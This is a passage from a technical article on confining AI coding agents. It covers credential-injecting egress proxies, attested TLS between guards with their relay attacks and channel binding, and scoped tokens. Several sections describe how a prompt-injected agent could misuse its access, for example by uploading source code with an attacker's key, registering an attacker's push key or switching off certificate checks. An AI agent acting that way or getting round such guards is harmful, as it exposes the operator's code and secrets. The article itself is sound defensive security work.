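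Removing credentials the agent supplies also helps prevent data theft. A malicious ticket can include the attacker's key for the same code host, which the agent could use to upload the company's source code to the attacker's account without contacting any forbidden host. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime prevents AI agents from stealing API keys* describes a router that strips agent-supplied credentials from calls to language models before it adds the real key. The same precaution makes sense for any service where outsiders can open accounts.

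### Cloudflare's outbound Workers

Cloudflare released outbound Workers for its sandboxes in April 2026. They are small JavaScript programs that run outside the sandbox's virtual machine but on the same machine. The operator writes a handler for a host name, and Cloudflare's network software passes every web request for that host to the handler. The handler can log, change or refuse the request, or add a key to it.

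The handler also receives the sandbox's identifier, so it can look up a different key for each sandbox. According to Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), an operator can replace a key in the handler's settings and the next request will use the new one, with no change inside the sandbox. An operator can also change the rules while the sandbox is running. In one example, the sandbox can reach GitHub and the npm package registry while it installs software, then loses all web access before the agent starts work. This would suit a task that needs no further downloads, but the repair agent would need a narrower rule that still lets it push.

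Each sandbox has its own temporary certificate authority, whose private key stays in a separate process outside the sandbox. If all sandboxes shared one authority, anyone who obtained its key could impersonate any website to all of them.

According to Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic*, a sandbox has internet access unless the operator turns it off. Handlers receive only traffic on ports 80 and 443, so if internet access is on, traffic on other ports goes straight out. The sample handler for GitHub adds the key to every request for that host, whatever the method or path. This hides the key from the agent but leaves the operator to write any restrictions on those requests. Cloudflare describes the added delay as minimal but gives no measurements.

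### Placeholders in NVIDIA OpenShell

OpenShell, NVIDIA's system for running agents in sandboxes, gives the agent a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real key in the agent's requests. Many programs won't start without a key in an environment variable, and the placeholder lets them run unchanged. According to NVIDIA's *Providers*, the proxy looks for placeholders in headers, in the query part of a web address, and in the path, where services such as Telegram put the key. Git often sends its password in the Basic format, which joins the user name and password and encodes them in base64, so the proxy decodes the header, swaps the placeholder for the key, and encodes it again. If the proxy can't resolve a placeholder, it rejects the request with an error.

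The proxy must limit where a placeholder works. If it replaced the placeholder in any outgoing request, the agent could send one to a permitted host where an attacker can read incoming requests, and the proxy would supply the real key. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* says that a placeholder resolves only for the hosts, ports and paths in the profile of the service it belongs to. An attacker who copies the placeholder to another machine can't use it there, because only the proxy can turn it into a key.

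OpenShell's policies also name the programs that may use each connection. The system records a cryptographic hash of the program file on first use and refuses the connection if the file later changes. These checks stop an unknown program from contacting the code host directly, but they add less protection against a malicious script, which can run the approved copy of Git.

By default, OpenShell logs requests that break a method or path rule but still forwards them. NVIDIA recommends using this audit mode to find out what traffic an agent needs and, once the operator has checked the rules, switching to enforcement, which blocks these requests.

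### Tool servers

A tool server avoids the need to intercept TLS. The agent calls a named tool with arguments, and the server, a separate program, builds the request to the outside service and adds the key. For the repair agent, the tool might take a repository, a branch and a patch. In Narasimha's Kubernetes design, the tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials. The gateway authenticates each call, checks its arguments and logs it.

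A tool call's arguments are easier to check than a web request. For example, a rule can compare the branch argument with the branch assigned to the task without parsing Git's protocol. However, someone has to write a tool for each operation, and the approach does not work for programs that make their own connections, such as compilers that download packages. The tool server can also become a confused deputy, because an attacker may control the agent that directs it. Narasimha therefore gives each class of tool server its own account and, where the agent acts for a user, would have the server allow only what both the user and the agent may do. He has not measured how well the design resists attacks.

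Many operators will need both a tool server, for the few operations that change important things, and an intercepting guard, for the ordinary web traffic of programs that nobody wants to rewrite.

### "Visible" but not readable

ClawLess, the framework by Lu and colleagues, has a formal version of this idea. Its model gives each part of the system a set of permissions for each file, socket or other object. The permissions are Read, Write, Append, NoExecute and Visible. Visible means that a program can refer to an object without access to its contents. The rule for credentials is

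∀*e*: Credential(*e*) ⇒ P(*e*, Agent) = Visible

where P(*e*, Agent) is the agent's set of permissions for the object *e*. Lu and colleagues use the same notation for the rule that a downloaded script never has more permissions than the agent:

P(*e*, Sandbox) ⊆ P(*e*, Agent) ⊆ P(*e*, Monitor)

Here "Sandbox" means the extra isolation around scripts the agent downloads, and "Monitor" means ClawLess's trusted components. The monitor can therefore have the Read permission it needs to use a key, but the agent and its scripts cannot.

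The published rules need a small correction because, taken literally, no configuration that includes a credential can satisfy them all. One rule gives the agent only the Visible permission for a credential, but another requires NoExecute among its permissions for every object, so that it cannot run downloaded scripts directly. Lu and colleagues presumably intend the agent to have both permissions for a credential.

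A larger gap is that Lu and colleagues don't describe a component that turns a reference into a working key. For files, they map Visible to the system call `stat`, which returns details such as a file's size, owner and dates. An agent can't log in to a code host with those, so some trusted component has to supply the key when it is needed. In OpenShell, the agent can pass a placeholder to a program and put it in a request, and the proxy replaces it with the key outside the sandbox.

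### Misuse through the guard

An attacker can no longer copy the key, but while the agent is running, any script in its sandbox can send requests to the guard, which adds the key to those its rules allow. If *K* is the set of requests that the key permits and *G* is the set that the guard forwards, the agent can make the requests in *K* ∩ *G*. A guard that adds the repair agent's key to every request for the code host leaves the agent with all of *K*, as if the key were in the sandbox, except that the attacker loses access when the operator stops the agent or changes the guard's rules.

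The operator can shrink *K* by giving the guard a narrower key, if the service issues one, and can shrink *G* with request rules. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* gives an example close to the repair agent's case. OpenShell's default policy lets an agent read from GitHub but refuses its pushes. The tutorial adds rules for one repository that allow GET requests for its list of branches and POST requests to two paths. Git fetches through the path ending in `git-upload-pack` and pushes through the one ending in `git-receive-pack`. A request for any other repository matches none of these rules.

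The sample policy still allows more than the repair agent needs. Its rules name a repository but no branch, because they cover only the request's method and path, and Git puts the branch in the body of the POST request. To enforce the one-branch rule, a guard would have to read the start of that body, where Git lists the branches to update. The company could also set the rule at the code host.

The policy also leaves gaps in other ways of reaching GitHub. It forbids the agent to delete a branch or change a branch's protection through GitHub's GraphQL API, but it allows every method on the repository's paths in the REST API, which offers the same two operations. The REST API also lets a repository's administrator register an additional key that can push. A hijacked agent with an administrator's token could register the attacker's key, and the attacker could then push from their own machine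 after the agent had stopped, even if the original key had been hidden from the agent. The policy also lets Python programs contact GitHub under an entry for package downloads that has no request rules, and NVIDIA states that the proxy allows any method and path on such an entry.

A rule meant to prevent an outcome has to block every request that can produce it, which usually means listing the few allowed requests and refusing the rest. Even with a good list, an agent can misuse an allowed request, for example by pushing a harmful patch to a permitted branch.

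The tutorial also undoes the protection by having the user paste the GitHub token into the conversation with the agent after setting up automatic injection. This puts the token in the model's context and inside the sandbox, where a malicious instruction can reach it. The page ends by recommending injection instead of pasting.

### Secrets in responses

A service may include the key in its response. Some debugging services repeat the headers they receive, and a badly written error page can do the same. NVIDIA states that OpenShell's proxy does not change the content of responses, so a repeated key would reach the agent.

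The best defence is to send the key only to paths that aren't expected to return it. The guard can also search each response for the key and remove it. This catches a plain copy but can miss one that the service has encoded or split into pieces. Searching doesn't help with secrets the guard has never held, such as a new access token that the service creates at the agent's request. The guard has to refuse requests that create such tokens.

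Programs can also leak keys through error messages. NVIDIA warns that some software includes the whole request, including credentials, in its error reports, and that OpenShell does not redact this output. A placeholder limits the damage because the program inside the sandbox has no real key to report.

### Programs that reject the guard's certificate

Interception works only if each program in the sandbox trusts the guard's certificate authority, and programs keep their lists of trusted authorities in different places. Cloudflare's start-up software checks the places where the main Linux families usually keep these lists, and sets environment variables for Node.js, Python, Git and others. Cloudflare calls this a best effort. OpenShell sets six such variables.

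Interception does not work with every program. A program may accept only one particular certificate for its service, a practice known as pinning, and reject the proxy's. A service may require mutual TLS with a private key that the program holds, in which case the guard cannot log in for it. Newer programs may try HTTP/3, which runs over UDP and so bypasses a proxy that handles only TCP. In its interception guide, Freestyle, another sandbox provider, blocks UDP on port 443 so that these programs fall back to HTTPS over TCP, which the proxy can read.

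If a program refuses the proxy's certificate, the connection fails, which is inconvenient but safe. The danger arises when an operator works around this by telling OpenShell to pass the host's traffic through without decrypting it, because the proxy then cannot insert a key or apply request rules. OpenShell requires a further explicit exception to allow this for a service with a stored credential. Plain HTTP between the sandbox and the guard is often a better workaround if the program supports it. Cloudflare's handlers accept such requests, which stay on the same machine, and can use HTTPS for the onward connection.

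An agent that gets certificate errors may also try switching off certificate checks, as human programmers do. This matters less if the guard is the sandbox's only exit and checks the real service's certificate.

### One store of valuable keys

Credential injection puts many keys in one place. NVIDIA's *Credential Storage* calls the OpenShell gateway "the only system of record for stored credentials" in NemoClaw, a related NVIDIA product. A guard that decrypts traffic can also read everything the agents send and receive, including passwords, cookies and source code. Taking over the guard could therefore give an attacker more than taking over any single sandbox.

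A central key store should be compared with keeping copies of the same keys in the sandboxes, where code that the operator already assumes to be hostile could reach them and replacing a key would mean finding every copy. The central store gives the operator one place to protect keys, log their use and replace them. It is the better arrangement if the guard is much harder to attack than a sandbox. That isn't guaranteed, because the guard has to interpret requests that a hostile agent wrote.

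An operator can limit the damage from a break-in by separating the key store from the proxy that reads traffic. Each sandbox can have its own proxy process, which receives only the keys for that sandbox's task. A flaw in how the proxy handles web requests would then expose a few keys instead of all of them. Giving each key narrow permissions and replacing it often reduces the damage further.

These measures do not protect the guard from someone who controls the machine it runs on. That person can normally read the memory of every program on the machine, including keys and decrypted requests, and could replace the guard with an altered copy that hands out keys freely.

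## How does a guard prove what software is at the other end?

A confidential VM stops the host's administrator from reading the guard's keys in memory. Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA all provide this protection. But the administrator can still start an altered guard in place of the real one, so a remote machine has to detect the substitution before it sends anything confidential.

Suppose the company's repair agent and test agent each have a guard. When the repair agent asks for a test run, the repair guard sends unreleased source code to the test guard, which lets that code run on its machine. Each guard therefore has a reason to check the other.

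### The mutual TLS handshake

The guards begin with mutual TLS 1.3. The repair guard opens the connection, so it is the client, and the test guard is the server.

1. The repair guard chooses a secret random number *x* and sends *X* = *g*ˣ, called its key share, in a message called ClientHello. The number *g* is public, and the arithmetic is of a kind in which nobody can feasibly work back from *X* to *x*.
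2. The test guard chooses its own secret *y* and sends *Y* = *g*ʸ in a ServerHello. Both guards can now compute *g*ˣʸ, but someone who has seen only *X* and *Y* cannot. From this shared secret and the messages so far, the guards derive keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake.
3. The test guard sends a CertificateRequest, which makes the authentication mutual, and its own certificate. It then sends CertificateVerify, a signature over the handshake so far, made with the certificate's private key. Its last message, Finished, contains a checksum of the handshake that only someone with the shared secret can compute.
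4. The repair guard checks that an authority it trusts issued the certificate for the right name, and that the signature and checksum are correct.
5. The repair guard sends its own Certificate, CertificateVerify and Finished messages, and the test guard makes the same checks.

Because the signatures cover the key shares, an attacker in the middle cannot replace *Y* with their own share unless they can also sign as the test guard. The handshake therefore proves that a holder of each private key took part in this exchange. As Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, someone who steals a certificate's private key can impersonate its owner on new connections, but cannot use that key to decrypt an honest connection, whose keys depend on *x* and *y*.

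The handshake does not prove where a private key is or what program uses it. Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) note in *Attested Secure Channel Establishment* that a compromised server can still present a valid certificate. If the administrator gives the test guard's key to an altered guard, every check in the handshake succeeds.

### Measurement, evidence and policy

Remote attestation supplies the missing information about software. When a confidential VM starts, trusted components of the machine compute a cryptographic hash, called the measurement, of what they load, such as the firmware, the operating system and the guard program. Changing even one byte of the guard changes the measurement.

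When the guard later needs evidence, the hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the firmware version and the security settings. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the signing key, called the attestation key, derives from a secret in the machine's root of trust, the hardware on which all the other checks depend. The processor's manufacturer issues certificates for the attestation key, so anyone can check that the report came from a genuine chip. The report also has a field, called the report data, where software in the virtual machine can put its own value.

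A verifier checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificates, then compares the report with a policy that lists the accepted measurements and can set other conditions, such as the oldest acceptable firmware. The repair guard can act as the verifier or use a separate service. In the background-check model, it forwards the test guard's evidence to that service and waits for a result. In the passport model, the test guard obtains a signed result in advance and presents it to every party that connects. Mihalcea and colleagues consider the background check essential when evidence must be as fresh as possible, and the passport better for large systems or when the verifier is slow or unreachable.

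Every new release of the guard has a new measurement, which the operator must add to the policy before installing the release. The operator should also remove the measurements of old releases with known flaws. A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is correct, so a guard with a serious bug still produces valid evidence as long as its measurement is in the policy.

Evidence also describes the machine only at the moment of signing, a point Sardar (2026) stresses in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*. This limit matters less for a guard, which runs one fixed program, than for an agent, which constantly downloads code and takes in new text. Mihalcea and colleagues describe a use case in which an AI agent must make a payment or change a configuration over a connection that is already open. Before the agent acts, the other side would receive fresh evidence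 of the agent's enabled capabilities, policy configuration and permissions. For the repair agent, the most useful evidence of this kind would cover its guard's current rules, because they limit what the agent can do.

### Two valid proofs from two machines

Suppose an attacker has stolen the test guard's certificate key and can redirect network traffic, but has not broken into the test guard's virtual machine. The attacker sets up an ordinary server with the stolen key, and the repair guard completes a handshake with it. When the repair guard requests evidence, the attacker opens a second connection to the real test guard, requests its evidence and passes that back. The certificate and the evidence are both valid, but the evidence describes a different machine from the one the repair guard is connected to.

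This is a relay attack. The attacker can read the source code, forward it to the real test guard and return the real test results, so neither agent notices anything wrong. Gu and colleagues call this outcome an endpoint-substitution relay. Asking for evidence that contains a nonce, a random number used only once, stops an attacker from replaying old evidence but doesn't prevent a relay, because the attacker can pass the nonce along too.

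A common defence is to put a hash of the test guard's public key in the report data. An attacker who uses a different key then fails the check. But the attacker in the example has the test guard's own key, so the relayed evidence matches. Gu and colleagues describe the problem in terms of three things that an attacker might have:

- *T*, the means to pass the identity check, such as a stolen certificate key
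- *R*, access to a running protected machine that the policy accepts
- *B*, a copy of the secret that the evidence vouches for

They show that *T* with *R*, or *T* with *B*, is enough for the attack if the attacker's set-up also passes the protocol's other checks and lets the attacker read the request. If the evidence attests to the certificate key itself, an attacker who steals that key has both *T* and *B*, so attestation adds no protection against them.

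In a diversion attack, the evidence describes the machine at the other end, but the attacker has steered the connection to the wrong machine, one that runs exactly the same software and therefore has the same measurement. This matters if the attacker owns that machine and can tamper with its hardware. Mihalcea and colleagues therefore list a cryptographic link between the evidence and a particular machine among the properties that some uses require.

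### Before, during or after the handshake

Sardar classifies designs by when the hardware signs the evidence. In pre-handshake attestation, it signs before the connection begins, and the evidence usually travels in the certificate. *Insights from Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) puts Intel's RA-TLS in this group. Sardar quotes Yaroslav Rosomakho, a participant in the standards discussion, who lists three advantages: TLS stays unchanged, applications stay unchanged, and caching is possible. Rosomakho adds that a short validity period and a trustworthy clock can be good enough for some deployments. Sardar replies that a confidential VM has no clock it can trust, so the evidence could be any age.

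Intra-handshake attestation, also called early attestation, puts the evidence in the TLS handshake. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, argue that this keeps the whole mechanism in one component. Security then does not depend on application code, which they consider less reliable than widely shared infrastructure. By the time it ends, the handshake has established each side's identity and the state of its software, and applications need at most some configuration.

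Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems, which built such a system, found that verification can take far longer than a normal handshake and trigger timeouts, and that TLS error messages contain too little information to explain a failed check. In a quick test for Sardar, he measured a median of 140 milliseconds to connect and deliver evidence with AMD's SEV-SNP, and 1,020 milliseconds with Intel's TDX. Verifying the TDX evidence took another 340 milliseconds, mostly for requests to remote services, which caching could reduce. A local network connection took about half a millisecond, so Rudy doubts that saving a round trip is worthwhile. Rosomakho objects that this depends on distance, since round trips between continents take much longer.

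Early attestation also has a privacy problem. A TLS server authenticates itself before the client does, so a stranger can connect and read details of the server's hardware and firmware. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the passport model with a result that reveals only selected details.

Post-handshake attestation starts once the TLS connection is established. It requires no changes to TLS, the server can authenticate the client before revealing anything, and either side can ask for new evidence later without reconnecting. Ayoub Benaissa, another implementer whom Sardar quotes, reports that his team had a full demonstration working within weeks. The main disadvantage is that some program must hold back all application data until the check succeeds. Rosomakho proposes a separate gate between TLS and the application to do this. A guard is already such a gate. Wu and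 colleagues chose post-handshake attestation for Grimlock.

### Binding evidence to one connection

Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, propose a post-handshake design to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the standards for TLS. It builds on an existing standard that lets either end of an open TLS connection present a further certificate. The repair guard sends a request that contains a fresh nonce. The test guard replies with a certificate that carries the evidence, a signature, and a Finished message. In slides from March 2026, Sardar, Fossati and colleagues compute the evidence as follows, where || means joining two values:

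EKM = TLS-Exporter("attestationRD", nonce, *L*)

report data = Hash(public key || EKM)

evidence = Sign(attestation key, report data || device state)

TLS-Exporter is a standard TLS function that derives *L* bytes from a secret that both ends of the connection have. That secret depends on the connection's shared secret and the handshake messages. The result, called exported keying material (EKM), is different for every connection. Including the EKM in the evidence is a form of channel binding, which ties a proof to one live connection.

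In the relay attack, the attacker has one connection to the repair guard, with exported value EKM₁, and another to the test guard, with EKM₂. The test guard computes its report data from EKM₂, the value for its own connection. The repair guard requires EKM₁, so it rejects the evidence. The check works even if the attacker has the certificate key.

Each term in the formulas prevents a different attack or confusion:

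- The nonce prevents replay of evidence from earlier on the same connection. It also lets the guards repeat the check during a connection that lasts for hours.
- The label "attestationRD" keeps this value separate from others that the guards derive from the same connection. *L* only sets its length.
- The EKM prevents relay from another connection.
- The public key is the one that the test guard used in the handshake. Including it stops an attacker from attaching the evidence to a key that somebody created outside the protected machine.
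- The device state includes the measurement, which reveals altered software.
- The signature prevents anyone without an attestation key from inventing a report.

The remaining two messages tie the evidence to the test guard's identity. The test guard uses a long-term identity key to sign the certificate message, which includes the evidence, along with a second exported value. A third exported value is the key for the Finished checksum. A connection diverted to another machine running the same software then fails, unless that machine also has the long-term key.

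The formulas rely on the test guard to compute the EKM itself. The attacker knows EKM₁ because it is one end of the connection to the repair guard. If the attacker could get the test guard's hardware to sign report data containing that value, the relay would succeed. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues therefore require that only signed code can start generating evidence, and that the measurement cover the TLS software and the code for the post-handshake exchange. The private key must also never leave the protected machine. TLS lets two ends resume an earlier connection with a shortened handshake, so the software must also make sure that a resumed connection has passed attestation.

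### The formal analyses

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) examines seven ways to tie evidence to a handshake still in progress. These bind the evidence to a nonce, to the server's public key, to an early exported value, or to combinations of them. The analysis used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol and treats cryptographic operations as ideal. The paper reports that all seven are insecure because none binds the evidence to the keys that encrypt application data, so a client can accept evidence from one machine and send its data to another.

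The result assumes that the attacker has the server's private TLS key. It is still relevant, because one purpose of attestation is to protect a client when that key is no longer safe. An attacker can also learn the key without a break-in. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues mention predictable random numbers and copied virtual machines as ways this can happen, and cite a fault in which some AMD Zen 5 processors returned insufficiently random values while signalling success.

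The models cover only server authentication, so they do not directly apply to two guards that use mutual TLS. But mutual TLS is unlikely to prevent the attack on early attestation, because the server sends its evidence before the client has to authenticate. An attacker can collect the evidence and abandon the connection. In a post-handshake design, the server can require the client's certificate before sending its evidence.

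As a result of these findings, the relay flaw in Cocos AI, a platform for confidential computing, received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Two companies, Edgeless Systems and Privasys, published their own advisories, and Privasys moved two of its libraries to post-handshake attestation in September 2026. The draft also lists advisories with scores of 9 and above, but not all of them show a weakness in early attestation itself. In one, a programming mistake meant Cocos AI's software could accept AMD evidence with empty report data. The same mistake would defeat a post-handshake design. Another concerns policies that failed to detect some substituted software images.

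Sheffer and colleagues have since changed their design, and the new version is not among the seven. It derives the binding value, or binder, from the ClientHello, the ServerHello and the server's public key:

base = HKDF-Expand-Label(0, "attestation base", Hash(ClientHello…ServerHello), hash length)

binder = HKDF-Expand-Label(base, "attestation", Hash(public key), hash length)

TLS uses the function HKDF-Expand-Label to derive one value from another. The function's first input is normally a secret, but here it is a string of zeros, so anyone who has the two messages and the public key can compute the binder. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues argue that a binder without a shared secret cannot prevent relay. Sheffer and colleagues reply that the binder has to be unique but does not have to be secret. Each side contributes a fresh key share, so no two connections have the same binder.

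The reply seems sound if TLS runs inside the protected machine. To obtain evidence with the right binder, an attacker would have to pass the test guard's own *Y* to the repair guard, and without *y* the attacker could not decrypt what followed. A secret binder would not obviously be safer, since the attacker also knows the EKM of the connection to the repair guard. Both designs fail if the attacker can get a value of its choice signed. That risk is greater when TLS runs outside the protected machine, because the host then supplies the value. Sheffer and colleagues allow this arrangement, but concede that the binder alone does not secure TLS software there and that their design still needs formal validation. Ritz, who has a competing proposal, told an IETF mailing list that he is analysing the new binder formally.

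The post-handshake design does not have a complete proof either. Sardar wrote in July 2026 that nobody knew of an attack on post-handshake attestation and that work on a formal proof was continuing.

None of these designs is a standard yet. The page for the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* group lists only a document on use cases as adopted. The early-attestation and post-handshake proposals, both revised in September 2026, remain individual drafts, which anyone may submit. Four of the five people who wrote the early-attestation draft also co-wrote the post-handshake one. At an IETF meeting in March 2026, the group's chairs listed the initial early-attestation proposal as out of scope and said they would judge proposals against the adopted use cases. The group's charter, which Sardar quotes, forbids changes to existing TLS messages or to how TLS derives its keys.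 An operator who builds on either draft now should expect details to change. For instance, the January text of the post-handshake draft used a different label and put the nonce directly into the hash.

### The delay for each connection

Gu and colleagues built TLSLatch, which adds attestation to existing programs without changing their TLS software. An observer inside the server's confidential VM watches for the ServerHello and has the hardware sign a hash of *Y*, but only for connections that end on its own machine. On the client, a gate lets the ClientHello out and holds back everything after it until the evidence arrives and matches the *Y* that the client received. The evidence travels in parallel with the handshake, so the two delays overlap.

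An attacker with a stolen certificate key can still answer the client with their own *Y*, but cannot get evidence for it. Gu and colleagues prove by hand that an attacker cannot read a request with the stolen key alone. The proof assumes that attackers cannot forge evidence, that *y* and the keys derived from it stay in the protected machine, and that both sides perform full handshakes, with resumption turned off. The proof also supports the view that a public value can bind evidence safely if the protected machine signs only for its own connections.

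The TLSLatch tests used a server with a confidential VM from Hygon, a Chinese processor maker. A 1-kilobyte request over a new connection took 6.09 milliseconds from a Linux client, 13.04 from Windows and 10.53 from macOS, between 2.89 and 5.84 milliseconds more than with ordinary TLS. Producing the signed report took 3.37 milliseconds on average, and checking it took 0.24. For a 64-megabyte transfer, the total time rose by 4.6 percent on Linux and less on the other two, because the gate is not involved after the check.

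When both ends attested, as two guards would, a 1-kilobyte request and reply took 8.88 milliseconds, compared with 2.19 for ordinary TLS. These figures come from a fast local network and one type of processor. Rudy measured much longer times on AMD and Intel machines, though he used different software. An operator should therefore measure on the actual hardware.

The number of new connections per second may be a tighter limit than the delay. With 64 requests in progress at once, TLSLatch handled about 271 requests a second, because the hardware produced reports one at a time. A variant that attests connections in batches handled 2,894, or 94 percent of the ordinary rate. But it took more than four seconds to confirm the oldest connection in a batch, and the data had already been sent by then, which is too late for unreleased source code. The two guards could instead keep one attested connection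 open for many requests and periodically ask for new evidence.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

All of these designs assume that the hardware protects its secrets. Two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, let someone with physical access to a server extract secrets from protected memory. According to Sakurai, the attestation key is one of these secrets on some processors, including those with Intel's TDX. Anyone with that key can forge validly signed evidence with any measurement. A full fix requires changes to the processors' memory encryption, and Sakurai does not consider it realistic to wait for them.

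Ordinary evidence shows that a genuine chip of a certain type signed the report, but not whose building the chip is in. An attacker can therefore buy such a chip and work on it at home, without getting into the company's data centre.

TEE Anchor, Sakurai's proposed remedy, adds this information. Each processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its evidence or in the manufacturer's certificates. When the company installs a server, it reads the identifier from this signed data and issues its own certificate containing it. A verifier first checks the evidence in the usual way, then checks that the processor's identifier matches the one in the company's certificate. Evidence forged with a key from the attacker's machine fails, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the attacker's processor. The company can also revoke its certificate for a server that it sells or suspects,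 without waiting for the manufacturer.

In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on both Intel TDX and the older Intel SGX. The Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware was available. Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors. AMD can issue keys that identify a cloud provider, but Sakurai reads its documentation as excluding other organizations.

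The remedy brings back some of the trust that confidential VMs were meant to remove. The company must now rely on the data centre's operator to keep intruders, and the operator's own staff, away from the memory. Sakurai also excludes hardware that someone altered before delivery.

He argues that TEE Anchor can also mitigate relay attacks on designs that bind evidence to a certificate, because the key should leak only through a physical attack. But software bugs could leak the key too, as could the weak random numbers that Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues describe. If the test guard's key leaks in either of these ways, an attacker can relay evidence from the real test guard, and the identifier will be correct. The guards therefore need channel binding as well as a check on the machine's owner.

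### Attested software and permitted actions

In a short section on Agent2Agent, a protocol through which AI agents communicate, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues warn that early attestation can create significant risks for agents that rely on it. They add that evidence of an agent's technical state does not establish that anyone has the agent under control. The other party also has to know whether the agent's identity, authority and permissions fit the interaction, who is responsible for its actions, and whether someone can intervene. The section does not analyse the protocol's messages.

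The same distinction applies to guards. A successful check shows that the test guard is connected to an approved version of the repair guard on a machine the company owns, but not which agent is behind that guard or whether that agent's current task includes running tests. An approved guard can pass on a request from a hijacked agent, so the test guard needs a separate statement of what this caller may do.

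## What does an attested short-lived token permit, and for how long?

The test guard can get that statement from a token, a short message from a trusted server (the issuer) that sets out what the caller may do. Many systems use the JSON Web Token (JWT), a list of named fields called claims that the issuer signs. A recipient with the issuer's public key can check a token without contacting the issuer.

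### Bearer tokens and bound tokens

A bearer token, like an API key, works for anyone who has a copy. The token's signature prevents changes but not theft, and every service that accepts the token receives a usable copy. If the repair guard sent a bearer token to a test guard that an attacker had taken over, the attacker could try the same token at other services.

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) binds the token to a certificate. OAuth 2.0 is a widely used framework for issuing access tokens. The repair guard requests its token over mutual TLS, and the issuer puts a hash of the guard's certificate in the token. The repair guard then presents the token to the test guard over another mutual TLS connection. The test guard hashes the certificate from this connection and rejects the request if the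 hash doesn't match the one in the token. A thief can copy the certificate, which is public, but cannot complete the handshake without the certificate's private key.

The token arrives after the handshake, so the test guard must already be set to ask for a client certificate. If a load balancer in front of the recipient terminates the TLS connection, it has to pass on the certificate's details, and RFC 8705 does not specify how. A recipient that takes those details from any sender could accept a forged header.

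A certificate-bound token works on any connection made with the right private key, even if someone has stolen that key. A stricter design binds the token to a single connection, using the same exported value that ties attestation evidence to that connection. A scope token is a short-lived token that names the permitted action, the recipient, the expiry time and the connection. The issuer can create it only once the connection is open, and the guard needs a new one whenever it reconnects.

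### Identity without a stored secret

The issuer must identify the program requesting a token before issuing one. With workload identity, the platform identifies a running program (a workload) from what it is and where it runs, and gives it a credential that soon expires. Using a password instead would bring back the problem the token was supposed to solve, because the password would have to be stored safely.

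SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for such identities. A SPIFFE name looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://company.example/guard/repair`. The identities are usually issued by SPIRE, software that consists of a central server and a helper program on each machine.

1. The helper proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a statement signed by the cloud provider.
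2. The repair guard connects to the helper through a local socket. It presents no password.
3. The helper asks the kernel which process has connected, and can ask Kubernetes which pod and account that process belongs to.
4. SPIRE compares the answers with entries that the operator has registered.
5. If they match, the guard receives a private key and a certificate for its SPIFFE name, which it can use for mutual TLS.

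The certificates last one hour in the demonstration in Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026), and SPIRE renews them automatically.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have their own versions, which Narasimha recommends over fixed keys for agents on their clusters. Kubernetes assigns each program a service account, and the cloud provider maps that account to short-lived credentials. Commonly, the program gets those credentials by exchanging a signed token stored in a file inside the pod. Any code in the pod can read the file, so Narasimha turns off automatic delivery of Kubernetes tokens to pods that run code written by an agent.

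SPIRE's checks are called attestation, and Red Hat describes SPIRE identities on OpenShift, its Kubernetes platform, as "backed by attestation". The term does not necessarily mean hardware attestation. In a typical installation, SPIRE relies on the kernel, Kubernetes and the cloud provider to identify the workload correctly, and someone who controls one of them may be able to get an identity for an altered program.

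| Source of the identity | What the issuer relies on | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes account mapped to cloud credentials | The cluster's control plane and the cloud provider | No |
| SPIRE, with the machine identified by its cloud or cluster | That cloud or cluster, and the machine's kernel | No |
| SPIRE, with the machine identified by a security chip (TPM) | A key in the chip, and the machine's kernel | Of the machine's identity |
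| Issuer that checks a confidential VM's evidence | The processor and its manufacturer's certificates | Of the hardware and the loaded software |

According to TechStackups' summary of an IETF draft on agent identity, an issuer can require hardware attestation or a software measurement before issuing a credential. The recipient relies on the issuer's check, as in the passport model. If the issuer checks new evidence for every five-minute token, the recipient knows the check is at most about five minutes old.

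### Token exchange and AuthBridge

Dana, an engineer at the company, logs in and receives a token in her name. If the repair agent used that token, it would have all the access the token gives her, and the test guard could not distinguish the agent from Dana. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to trade her token for a more suitable one. The client sends the issuer a subject token, which identifies Dana, and can add an actor token, which identifies the agent. It also names the recipient and the permissions it requests. The issuer validates the tokens, applies its policy and returns a new token.

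The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An impersonation token names only Dana, so the recipient treats the agent as Dana, while a delegation token names Dana as the subject and the agent as the actor. A request without an actor token can produce only impersonation. A request that names several recipients and several permissions covers every permission at every recipient. Two permissions at three recipients make six combinations, some of which the agent may not need, so requesting a token for one recipient at a time is safer.

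AuthBridge is a working example. It belongs to Kagenti, an open-source project for running agents on Kubernetes, and uses Envoy, a common proxy, beside the service that forwards requests to agents. In Red Hat's demonstration, a user called Alice asks an agent called summarizer-tech to read a document:

1. Alice logs in through Keycloak, an identity server, and receives a token.
2. She chooses the agent, and her request goes to the agent service.
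3. Envoy intercepts the request before the service receives it.
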